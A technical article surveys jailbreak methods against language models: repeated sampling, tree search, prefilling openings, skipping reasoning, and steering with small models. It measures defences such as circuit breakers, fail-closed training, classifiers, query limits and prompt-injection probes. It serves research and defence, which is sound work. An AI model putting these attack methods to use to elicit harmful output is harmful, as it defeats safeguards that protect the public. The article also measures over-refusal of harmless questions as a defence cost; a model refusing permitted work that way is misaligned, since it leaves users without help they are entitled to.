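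Search is more useful for disproving a company's claim that a model cannot produce a certain answer at a given setting. One counterexample is enough, even if sampling would never have found it. Search can also provide examples for further safety training. For both purposes, people need to check the results, because search tends to pick out the judge's mistakes. In the revised version of Boa, a search judged an average of about 9,700 partial and complete answers per request. A quick filter set aside the obvious refusals, but false alarms on the rest can add up as they do in repeated sampling.

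The search also moves towards text that the judge scores highly, so it will tend to find harmless answers that the judge overrates. Lin and colleagues chose their judge for its high average agreement with human labels, but that doesn't rule out this problem. One result suggests that false alarms don't explain all of the search's successes. With a top-k of 5, the search succeeded on only three of the 128 requests against a model hardened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state during safety training. If the judge had been flagging harmless text at random, the search should have appeared to succeed much more often on this model too.

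## What changes when the adversary controls decoding

Repeated sampling and tree search both look for harmful answers that the model already gives with some probability. An adversary who runs the model's software can change those probabilities instead. The simplest way is prefilling, in which the adversary writes the opening words of the answer and the model continues it.

### Fixing the opening

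The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so it can be split into the probability of the opening $o$ and the probability of the rest $r$:

$$P(o, r \mid q) = P(o \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, o)$$

Prefilling fixes the opening of the model's answer, so the probability of that opening becomes 1. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers to a request begin with a certain compliant opening, and that 60% of the answers with that opening are harmful. Ordinary sampling produces a harmful answer with this opening about once in 1,700 attempts. Prefilling the opening raises the success rate to 60%.

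The second factor stays high when refusal training has mainly changed the first few tokens, as in shallow alignment. If training had also taught the model to stop after a compliant start, so that only 1% of continuations were harmful, prefilling would succeed 1% of the time.

An adversary who fixes the opening of a response prevents the model from sampling a refusal there. Raising the temperature is a weaker intervention. It flattens the distribution but never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so a refusal that was the most probable opening remains the most probable.

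A success rate under prefilling therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will see harmful answers. In the example, the rate is 60% with prefilling and 0.06% without it. A tester who can read token probabilities can multiply the opening's probability by the success rate after it to get a lower bound on the per-attempt probability without prefilling. The actual probability may be higher because other openings can also lead to harmful answers.

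Training against reworded prompts doesn't reliably protect against an attacker who fixes the opening of the response. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method aimed at prompt jailbreaks and also tests it on prefilling, which it treats as a separate threat. Prefilling's average success rate over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Llama 3 8B, however, the rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for openings of 5 to 25 tokens, so length made little difference on that model.

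### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest test of prefilling in February 2026. They tried 23 strategies on 50 open-weight models from six providers. As in their plain-request baseline, they used the ClearHarm requests and counted a success only when two judges agreed. Another language model wrote most of the openings, five for each request and strategy. The judges saw the request and the text the tested model produced, but not the prefilled opening, so the adversary's own words could not count towards a success.

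The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B. With all the strategies combined, success was close to 100% for nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, at 32% for the best strategy and 75% for all of them combined. Extra attempts explain little of this, since making the same number of attempts with plain requests succeeded on at most 16% of requests for each of these models except DeepSeek-R1.

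Struppek and colleagues picked the best strategy for each model after seeing the results, so an adversary would need some trial and error to match the single-strategy figures. Across the six models, no strategy averaged more than 74%. The combined rates are higher because the strategies failed on different requests.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, they were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that this family's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, may be responsible. That explanation is doubtful because GPT-OSS also has this design, and both of its sizes were about equally vulnerable.

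The comparison of model sizes used the combined success rate, which can hide large differences in how well models resist a single attempt. If one model resisted 80% of single attempts and another resisted 20%, and the attempts were independent, both would almost certainly give a harmful answer within 115 attempts. The comparison shows that size does not protect a model against a persistent adversary who can prefill, but it leaves open whether larger models resist a single attempt better.

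### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out its working before the final answer and can refuse at either stage. In the main tests, the fixed text came at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically produced the harmful material in their reasoning. Struppek and colleagues counted this as a success even if a refusal followed, because the material was usually well organised, with numbered steps or working code.

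That rule is reasonable for open-weight models, since whoever runs one can read all of its output. It would be less suitable for a closed service that hides its model's reasoning. Anthropic, for example, returns its models' reasoning to developers in encrypted form, according to its 2026 help page *Preserved thinking*.

GPT-OSS-120B behaved differently. When the fixed text came at the start of its reasoning, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests. The model usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused. When the attack skipped the reasoning and fixed the start of the final answer instead, the combined rate rose to at least 99%.

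Reasoning therefore supplied much of GPT-OSS's protection. Skipping it had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-R1, making that model safer under plain requests. Whether reasoning helps evidently depends on what the model has learned to do with it. The 99% for GPT-OSS also can't be attributed to prefilling alone, because the 1% baseline for plain requests came from the model with its reasoning intact.

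Openings written for a specific model did better still. Struppek and colleagues wrote one for GPT-OSS-120B that succeeded on 92% of requests with the reasoning left in place, matching the best general strategy with the reasoning skipped. Their opening for Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55%, and on 84% when they also cut the reasoning short. They did little to refine either opening, so the 75% that the general strategies reached on Qwen3-Next Thinking probably understates what a determined adversary could achieve.

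### What happens to the quality of the answers

A jailbroken answer is less useful to an adversary if the method also makes the model less competent. To measure this, Struppek and colleagues prefilled answers to harmless questions. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When they skipped the model's reasoning and fixed the opening of its answer, nearly all the prefilling strategies lowered its score, by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points.

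Most of that loss seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, lowered scores by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The two Qwen3-Next models, which also worked in their usual way, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 except under strategies that garbled the text.

The requests in ClearHarm mostly call for facts and require little reasoning, so a drop in mathematical ability may hardly matter. It could matter more for specialised technical questions, which the study did not include.

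Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled answers with those of "uncensored" versions of the same models, whose parameters others had altered to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, it picked the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases. It picked the uncensored version's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

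The comparison favoured prefilling because it used each side's most helpful answer to each request, and the prefilled side had up to 115 attempts while the uncensored side had five. The Qwen3-Next result is therefore stronger than it looks, and the GPT-OSS result is weaker.

In those five plain attempts, the uncensored versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Prefilling achieved about the same rates in 115 attempts. Someone who has the parameters and is willing to alter them, or to download an altered copy, gains little from prefilling. Its advantage is that it works on the original model with almost no preparation.

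### Estimating the effect of safety training from smaller models

Prefilling fixes only the first tokens of a response, whereas an adversary who controls the token probabilities can intervene at every step. An early example is the attack in *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which interfered directly with generation in four open-weight models and needed neither heavy computation nor careful prompts. Developers use a mild form of this control when they require a fixed format such as JSON, because the software then rules out every token that would break the format.

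An adversary who controls decoding can also use small models to steer a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2025; first released in January 2024) compared a small safety-tuned Llama 2 model with a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The two models' predictions differed most at the first few tokens, but even there they shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens. The researchers then shifted a larger model's predictions by the difference between the small models' predictions. They report that the larger model gave harmful answers to more than 99% of the requests in two test sets.

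The target models date from 2023, so that figure is out of date, but the amount of computation is still of interest. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter model adds only about 20% to the computation, far less than fine-tuning the large model would have required. As an answer went on, the two small models' predictions grew more similar, so the output increasingly followed the large model's own predictions.

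*Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) explains why two small models can reveal something about a large one by treating the question as a problem in combining forecasts. Suppose an employer has told an expert weather forecaster to understate the chance of rain. Two less skilled forecasters are also available, one honest and one given the same instruction. The difference between their two forecasts gives an estimate of how much the instruction changes a forecast, and so of what the expert really thinks.

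In the theory, $Y$ is the next token as it would have been before safety training. The large safety-tuned model predicts $P_t$, the small model without safety training predicts $P_h$, and the small safety-tuned model gives $P_{t|h}$, an estimate of what the large model will predict. Lu and colleagues make two assumptions:

$$\Pr[Y=y \mid P_h=p] = p(y), \qquad E[P_t \mid P_h] = P_{t|h}$$

The first is that the small model without safety training is calibrated, so that tokens to which it gives a 30% chance turn out to be the right ones 30% of the time. The second is that the small safety-tuned model predicts the large one correctly on average. Under these assumptions, the best correction produces a prediction $P^*$ whose expected error is lower than the large model's by at least the average divergence between the two small models:

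$$E\big[\ell(P_t,Y)-\ell(P^*,Y)\big] \ge E\big[D(P_h,P_{t|h})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. With the logarithmic error normally used to train language models, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (The theorem as printed has the two errors the wrong way round, which would mean that the correction made things worse. The surrounding text has it right.)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the small model without safety training gives the compliant one a probability of 90%, while the safety-tuned one gives it 5%. The divergence is then about 2.4. Reducing the logarithmic error by that much means the corrected model gives the right token about 11 times as much probability, in the geometric average. On a harmless question, the two small models assign nearly the same probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero and the theorem does not guarantee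 any improvement.

Under the theory, the small models supply only the size and direction of the shift, and the large model supplies the knowledge. If the correction recovers answers that the small models could not have given, safety training must have left that knowledge usable in the large model.

Lu and colleagues tested this with mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They targeted a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to refuse mathematical questions. The table shows the share of problems answered correctly in each of three sets of 300, with refusals counted as wrong.

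| MATH problems | Small model alone | Large model before it learned to refuse | Large model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 52% | 55% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 10% | 22% | 19% |

At every level, the corrected model did much better than the small one, so it was not just repeating the small model's answers. It recovered most or all of the original model's ability. The 79% is odd, because a correction should not improve on the original model. Lu and colleagues explain that the high scores arise because the hardest problems are more likely to go unanswered and so drop out of the accuracy figure. That can't account for the 79%, which includes every problem. Chance may explain part of the gap.

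This was an easy case for the theory. The same researchers had taught the target and one of the small models to refuse in the same way, so the second assumption probably held better than it would for a company's safety training. The refusal behavior was also shallow and had been added to a finished model.

The results were less consistent on GPT-OSS-120B, which had real safety training. One version of the correction succeeded about as often as the small model without safety training did alone, and every other version stayed below 30%. This doesn't show that the large model contributed any knowledge. One of the failed versions is the best under the logarithmic error, by the theorem, while the proof for the successful version covers only the case of two possible tokens. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in very small probabilities. The theory gives a reason to expect that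 some correction will work, but it didn't reliably predict which one.

Lu and colleagues call the theory's assumptions idealised and prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the small models depart from them. The theorem is about predicting one token at a time, so it doesn't cover errors that build up over a long answer. The models must also share a tokenizer, since the method compares their probabilities for the same tokens. The correction can only restore what the large model would have written before safety training, so it couldn't recover dangerous material that a developer had kept out of the pre-training data.

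### Levels of access

Each of these methods requires a certain degree of control over the model.

| What the adversary controls | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Resending a request, varying its wording, having another model rewrite it |
| Decoding settings | Raising the temperature or loosening the cut-offs |
| The opening of the answer | Prefilling |
| Token probabilities, read-only | Measuring the chance of a particular answer without sampling it |
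| Full weights | All of the above, plus gradient-based optimisation, steering with smaller models, and removing refusals altogether |

An attacker who can read token probabilities can't necessarily change them. For tree search and steering with smaller models, the attacker must also be able to choose the next token and have the model continue from it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their method could work on closed models that reveal some token probabilities, but they did not test this.

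A company that hosts a model decides which of these controls its users get. Some providers still allow prefilling, but Anthropic no longer does for its newest models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills the answer returns an error, developers should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and nobody can switch off the models' reasoning. The last restriction prevents the attack that was so effective on GPT-OSS.

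OpenAI has made similar changes. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no token probabilities. *Using GPT-6* lists the same restrictions for the other GPT-6 models whenever they reason before answering, but developers can turn reasoning off for some of the smaller ones.

These restrictions make jailbreaking harder, but that may not be why the companies introduced them. Anthropic has a related rule that stops developers from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning. The company says this rule is a defence against distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train another model.

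Withholding controls also affects outside testers. Without token probabilities, they can't use the method Jones and colleagues used to measure the probability of very rare answers directly, so they have to sample answers and count how often the rare ones appear. The company can still measure these probabilities, or give selected testers the access to do so. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters has every control in the table, and the developer can't take any of them back.

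## Defences tested against repeated attempts

Even if a company doesn't let users set the temperature, prefill responses or see token probabilities, they can still send the same prompt repeatedly, so its defences have to withstand many attempts. Training usually lowers the per-attempt probability $p$ without bringing it to zero, so the value of training as a defence depends on how many attempts an adversary can make.

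### What a tenfold reduction buys

For a 95% chance of at least one success, an adversary needs enough attempts $N$ to bring the chance of total failure, $(1-p)^N$, down to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Dividing $p$ by ten therefore multiplies $N$ by ten. The costs in the table use the roughly 9 cents per attempt that Hughes and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o in 2024.

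| Per-attempt probability | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | $27 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $270 | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $2,700 | 0.5% |

If a defence cut $p$ tenfold for every request in a test set, an attacker would need ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave harmful answers to 63% of requests within 1,000 augmented attempts and 78% within 10,000. With such a defence, 10,000 attempts would succeed on 63% of requests instead of 78%. This is a modest gain against someone willing to make 10,000 attempts, but the gain would be large against someone who can make only 50.

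### Training refusals to hold for longer

Qi and colleagues, who documented shallow alignment, also tried to fix it by fine-tuning Llama 2-7B on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so that the model learned to recover after a bad start. This training should make it less useful for an attacker to get the model to begin complying.

Beyer and colleagues attacked this model with GCG, which optimises a string added to the prompt. After five optimisation steps, sampling 50 answers per request succeeded on only 4% of requests. After 250 steps, sampling one answer still succeeded on only 4%, but sampling 50 succeeded on 52%. Because of the training, an adversary had to optimise the string first, which takes a good deal of computing, but the model still wasn't safe after that optimisation.

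Beyer and colleagues conjecture that the model learned to recover only from the kind of harmful opening in its training examples. They point to their entropy objective, which spreads probability over many first tokens and reached 55% with 50 answers. But GCG's usual objective, which aims for a standard agreeable opening, did almost as well, so unfamiliar openings can't be the whole explanation.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Zachary Coalson and Sanghyun Hong report another weakness in the same kind of training. After the training, Gemma 2-9B's refusals still depended on one internal signal. A jailbreak that disguises the wording of a request reduced that signal by 96% and succeeded 82% of the time, the same rate as before the training. When the researchers restored the signal during generation, the success rate fell to zero, while adding a random signal of the same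 strength left it at 80%.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a defence from 2024, act on the model's internal states rather than its wording. Training changes the states that accompany harmful content so that a harmful answer should turn into nonsense wherever it begins.

Circuit breakers held up much better in Beyer and colleagues' test. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests when one answer was sampled per request and 11% when 50 were. The entropy objective reached only 7%.

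The protection failed more often under a longer attack. Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request and succeeded on 52% of requests to the protected model, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. They also succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet, a commercial model from the security company Gray Swan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, but only after adjusting its system prompt.

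The 11% and 52% figures are compatible, because Hughes and colleagues made 200 times as many attempts, used a different attack and counted partial answers as harmful. But a developer who saw only the 11% figure, from 50 attempts, could easily have assumed the other 89% of requests were safe.

### Several separate ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is "fail-open", like a lock that opens when the power fails. Their starting point is the *refusal direction*, a pattern in the long list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state. One way to estimate it is to subtract the average state on harmless prompts from the average state on harmful ones:

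$$r = E_{\text{harmful}}[h] - E_{\text{harmless}}[h]$$

Here $h$ is the internal state at a given layer and token. When the researchers removed this one direction from four ordinary models, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. All six jailbreaks they examined weakened the same direction, by up to 83%.

Their training tries to give the model several separate ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when one fails. It repeats the following steps ten times:

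1. Search the current model for a direction whose removal stops it refusing.
2. Add that direction to the list of those found so far, and build an operation that removes them all from the internal state.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while that operation is running.
4. In the same fine-tuning, keep its predictions on 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's, without removing anything.

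The operation in the second step is

$$h \mapsto h - Q_k Q_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. The product $Q_k Q_k^\top h$ is the part of the state that lies along those directions. If a state consisted of three numbers, (5, 2, 1), and the first direction lay along the first number, the model would have to learn to refuse using (0, 2, 1). If the next direction lay along the second number, only (0, 0, 1) would remain. Since training blocks all the earlier signals, the model has to develop a new one each time.

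On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version trained with only the latest direction blocked each time, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. Cumulative removal during training therefore makes the refusals independent.

The independence is limited, since only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways their search can't detect. A fresh search of the finished Llama 3 8B also found a new direction, and removing it led the model to give harmful answers to 17% of requests. That is far below the original model's 93%, but a single point of failure partly remained.

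Across five models and six jailbreaks, the training cut the average success rate from 28% to 1.6%. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs a model's internal state during safety training, had a rate of 2.1%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

### The test with 7,200 attempts

Coalson and Hong then ran Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly alters the prompt before each attempt, on two of the models. They compared their method with deeper refusal training, LAT, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and DeepRefusal. CAT trains the model on slightly altered versions of the numbers that represent its input. DeepRefusal removes a single refusal direction at random points during training. The table also shows the share of XSTest questions each model answered. These questions are harmless but sound harmful, so a low share means the model refuses too much.

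| Defence | Llama 2-7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama 2-7B, 7,200 attempts | XSTest answered | Gemma 2-2B, 1,200 attempts | Gemma 2-2B, 7,200 attempts | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 98% | 72% | 73.9% | 82% | 98% |
| Deeper refusal training | 40.7% | 58% | 30% | 7.8% | 12% | 40% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 22% | 20% | 32.9% | 48% | 64% |
| LAT | 9.6% | 20% | 10% | 6.0% | 10% | 76% |
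| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% | 60% | 1.3% | 8% | 34% |
| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% | 46% | 7.5% | 12% | 88% |

Fail-closed training did best on Llama 2-7B, but on Gemma 2-2B, DeepRefusal and LAT both had lower attack success rates than fail-closed training after 7,200 attempts. Every final figure is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. If so, the gap between 8% and 12% is two requests and could easily be due to chance.

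The defences differed more in how quickly the attack success rate rose with more attempts. If every request had the same tiny chance $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, six times as many attempts would succeed on almost six times as many requests. On Llama 2-7B, going from 1,200 attempts to 7,200 multiplied the rate by 1.7 for fail-closed training, 1.4 for deeper refusal training, 1.3 for CAT, and about 2.1 for LAT and DeepRefusal. On Gemma 2-2B, the rate rose by a factor of 1.6 for fail-closed training and about six for DeepRefusal.

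That last figure makes DeepRefusal's lead look fragile. Coalson and Hong used Hughes and colleagues' software, which estimates the earlier part of a curve by shuffling the attempts in each run. A request that first succeeded on the final attempt therefore counts as a sixth of a success at 1,200 attempts. A sixth of 8% is 1.3%, the published figure, so DeepRefusal's few failures must have come late. Judging by the figures for other numbers of attempts, they came at around attempt 6,000 on average. The test might have found no failures if it had stopped at 4,000 attempts, and many more if it had continued to 20,000.

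Shuffling also makes every curve seem to level off at the end. The rate for fail-closed training on Llama 2-7B was 13.5% after 4,800 attempts, 13.9% after 6,000 and 14.0% after 7,200. This doesn't show a ceiling, because after shuffling, even a request that first succeeded on the last attempt would count as 83% of a success at 6,000. At least one more request evidently succeeded for the first time in the last 1,200 attempts, since the figure at 6,000 would otherwise have been exactly 14%.

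False positives are less of a worry here than in most tests of this size. If there were 50 requests, the judge marked no answers as harmful for 43 of them, even after 7,200 attempts at each on the defended Llama 2-7B. That is about 310,000 answers, so the judge's false-positive rate on those requests was probably below one in 100,000. It could still have misjudged answers to the other seven.

### What the protection costs

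The main drawback of these defences is that models answer fewer harmless questions that sound harmful. Fail-closed training lowered the share of XSTest questions answered from 98% to 88% for Gemma 2-2B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2-7B. DeepRefusal had a low attack success rate on Gemma, but that model answered only 34% of the questions.

Part of this advantage may come from the training data, which included 200 other questions from XSTest. The test used only 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, fail-closed training hardly changed how often either model complied.

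General ability fell only slightly. Gemma's average accuracy on six standard tests went from 61.2% to 60.3%, and its conversation score from 6.8 to 6.4 out of 10. Deeper refusal training lowered the same figures to 45.5% and 4.0, so some of its apparent safety on Gemma may come from damage to the model.

The results on a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, were similar. The six jailbreaks succeeded less often on average against DeepRefusal than against fail-closed training (0.7% against 1.9%), but DeepRefusal answered only 38% of the XSTest questions, while the fail-closed model answered all of them. Coalson and Hong did not report a Best-of-N test for Granite, and none of their models reasons before answering.

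They also did not test an optimised prompt followed by many sampled answers, the combination that defeated deeper refusal training. In their GCG test on Llama 2-7B, the attack succeeded 3.5% of the time against deeper refusal training. Beyer and colleagues measured a similar rate, 4%, with one answer, but 52% with 50 answers. Fail-closed training did a little better, at 1.5%, but that rate could also be higher with 50 answers.

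### Reduction or removal

A model with a very low $p$ may still be able to help with a harmful request. If all 7,200 attempts at a request fail, $p$ for that request under that attack is below about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. An adversary with 100,000 attempts could still succeed, and so could one using a different attack.

To show that a defence has removed a harmful ability, testers would have to try to bring the ability back. The attack success rate should stay flat as the number of attempts grows by several powers of ten. Prefilling, changes to the model's internal state, and a little fine-tuning should also fail to bring back harmful answers. The most demanding test compares the defended model with one that never had the dangerous material in its training data. If the defended model learns the material from a few examples much faster, it had kept most of it.

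By this standard, fail-closed training reduces harmful answers but does not prevent them. Prefilling still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the defended Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong also switched off the internal units most closely linked to safety. On the ordinary version of that model, harmful answers rose to 88% and general accuracy dropped by 13%. On the defended version, harmful answers rose to 78% and accuracy dropped by nearly 25%, so an attacker would have to do more damage to the defended model to disable its refusals.

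The defence can still be useful to a developer whose users can only send prompts, who needs $p$ to be low for prompts but may not need the knowledge to be gone. Whether the knowledge is gone matters far more for an open-weight model, because anyone can try these interventions on it.

### Classifiers, query limits and fixed settings

A company that hosts a model can add safeguards around it. A classifier can screen prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. The company can also limit how often someone may send suspicious requests and prevent users from changing the decoding settings.

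An output classifier multiplies $p$ by the share of harmful answers it misses. If the model complies on 1% of attempts and the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, provided the two failures are independent. Correlated failures change this calculation, and the change grows with the number of attempts.

Suppose a model complies with each request on 10% of attempts, and a classifier misses 1% of harmful answers overall. If the misses fall at random, 1,000 attempts per request succeed on 63% of requests. If the classifier instead misses every harmful answer to one request in 100 and catches all the rest, 1,000 attempts per request succeed on only 1% of requests. But the classifier doesn't protect against those requests, so ten attempts at any one of them have a 65% chance of success. A test with one answer per request would give the same miss rate in both cases.

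Two safeguards protect less against repeated attempts when they miss the same harmful answers. If two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, both miss one in 10,000, and an adversary would need about 30,000 harmful answers from the model for a 95% chance of getting one through. If the second classifier misses half of what the first one misses, one in 200 gets through, and about 600 answers give the same chance. Classifiers trained on similar data are likely to share errors in this way, so a company can't find their combined miss rate by multiplying the separate rates.

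Resending an unchanged prompt can lead an output classifier to make an error, because the classifier checks a new answer on each attempt. A classifier that checks only prompts receives the same text every time.

Query limits cap $N$. With a limit of 50 attempts, an adversary has a 39% chance of success at a $p$ of 1% and a 0.5% chance at a $p$ of 0.01%. Better training and a query limit therefore reinforce each other, because a tenfold reduction in $p$ only delays an adversary with unlimited attempts but can stop one who has 50. A per-user limit does little to prevent accidental failures among millions of people who each ask once.

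Fixing the decoding settings prevents attackers from changing them to raise $p$. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the chance of compliance from 1% to 9.1%. If a company fixed the temperature at 1, an attacker would need about nine times as many attempts as at 2.

The evidence that such layers work comes mostly from the companies that use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the outside testers 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 cybersecurity prompts to Fable 5.1 with its safeguards running and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic had called the cybersecurity safeguards on its previous models,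 Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

No successes in 6,700 prompts would put the success rate below about 0.05% if the prompts were independent draws from one source. But testers vary their approach, and the totals cover many tasks, so the totals don't show how many attempts the model withstood on any single task. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per task and learn from each blocked call. The card reports only that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, and doesn't show how the success rate rose over the 400 calls.

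Tighter classifiers also block more legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cybersecurity, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. A company can adjust this margin without retraining the model.

Someone who runs an open-weight model does not have to use any of these safeguards. The developer can publish a classifier with the parameters but cannot make the user run it, and no company counts the attempts or fixes the temperature. Training-based defences are part of the parameters, but the user can alter those too, and Coalson and Hong did not test whether fine-tuning could remove their defence.

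### What developers and governments report

The most complete public data on attack success by number of attempts is for prompt injection, a related attack on AI agents. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, and succeeds if the agent follows it while working for someone else. These figures are not jailbreak rates, because the user has asked for nothing harmful, but the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts in the same way.

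Gray Swan built one of the main tests with several AI companies and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The test grew out of public competitions described in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper whose co-authors include staff of both government bodies. The version in the September card covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models.

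| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by 0.3 percentage points after one attempt and by 3.8 after 15, so more attempts can separate models that look equally safe on an easy test. Such differences are getting harder to see on common tests. OpenAI writes in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have already saturated the usual robustness evaluations.

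The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In almost a quarter of the runs, a classifier intervened and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The attacks also came from a fixed collection, and Anthropic warns in the same card that such collections can give false confidence, since a model may resist known attacks and fail against new ones.

A second test in the card addresses this with an attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario, with and without probes, which are classifiers that look for injected instructions. The last column below shows how many scenarios would have failed if the successes had been spread evenly.

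| Model, with reasoning | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

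The successes cluster in certain scenarios, as they do with harmful requests. For Fable 5.1, the probes prevented 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success by only 42%. The rate per attempt alone therefore overstates how much the probes help against a persistent attacker. The test deliberately favours the attacker, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task and then try 200 times unnoticed.

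Earlier system cards show that attack success rates can rise steeply with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model used a computer's graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

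Figures from different cards aren't comparable, though some of the rapid progress these numbers suggest is probably real. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, while the September card gives 4.8%. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and had begun requiring outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on.

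The September card gives much less information about directly harmful requests. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the developer interface without a system prompt, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's website. Anthropic graded strictly, so the failures include many answers that discouraged drug use but gave some practical detail. The tests also ran without the classifiers that protect the public version.

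Each of these percentages is an average over single answers. If every request had the same 5.33% chance of failure, 50 attempts at each would get a harmful answer to about 94% of them. If the model instead always failed on the same 5.33% of requests and never on the rest, the total would stay at 5.33% after 50 attempts. On the website, the range after 50 attempts is 0.47% to 21%.

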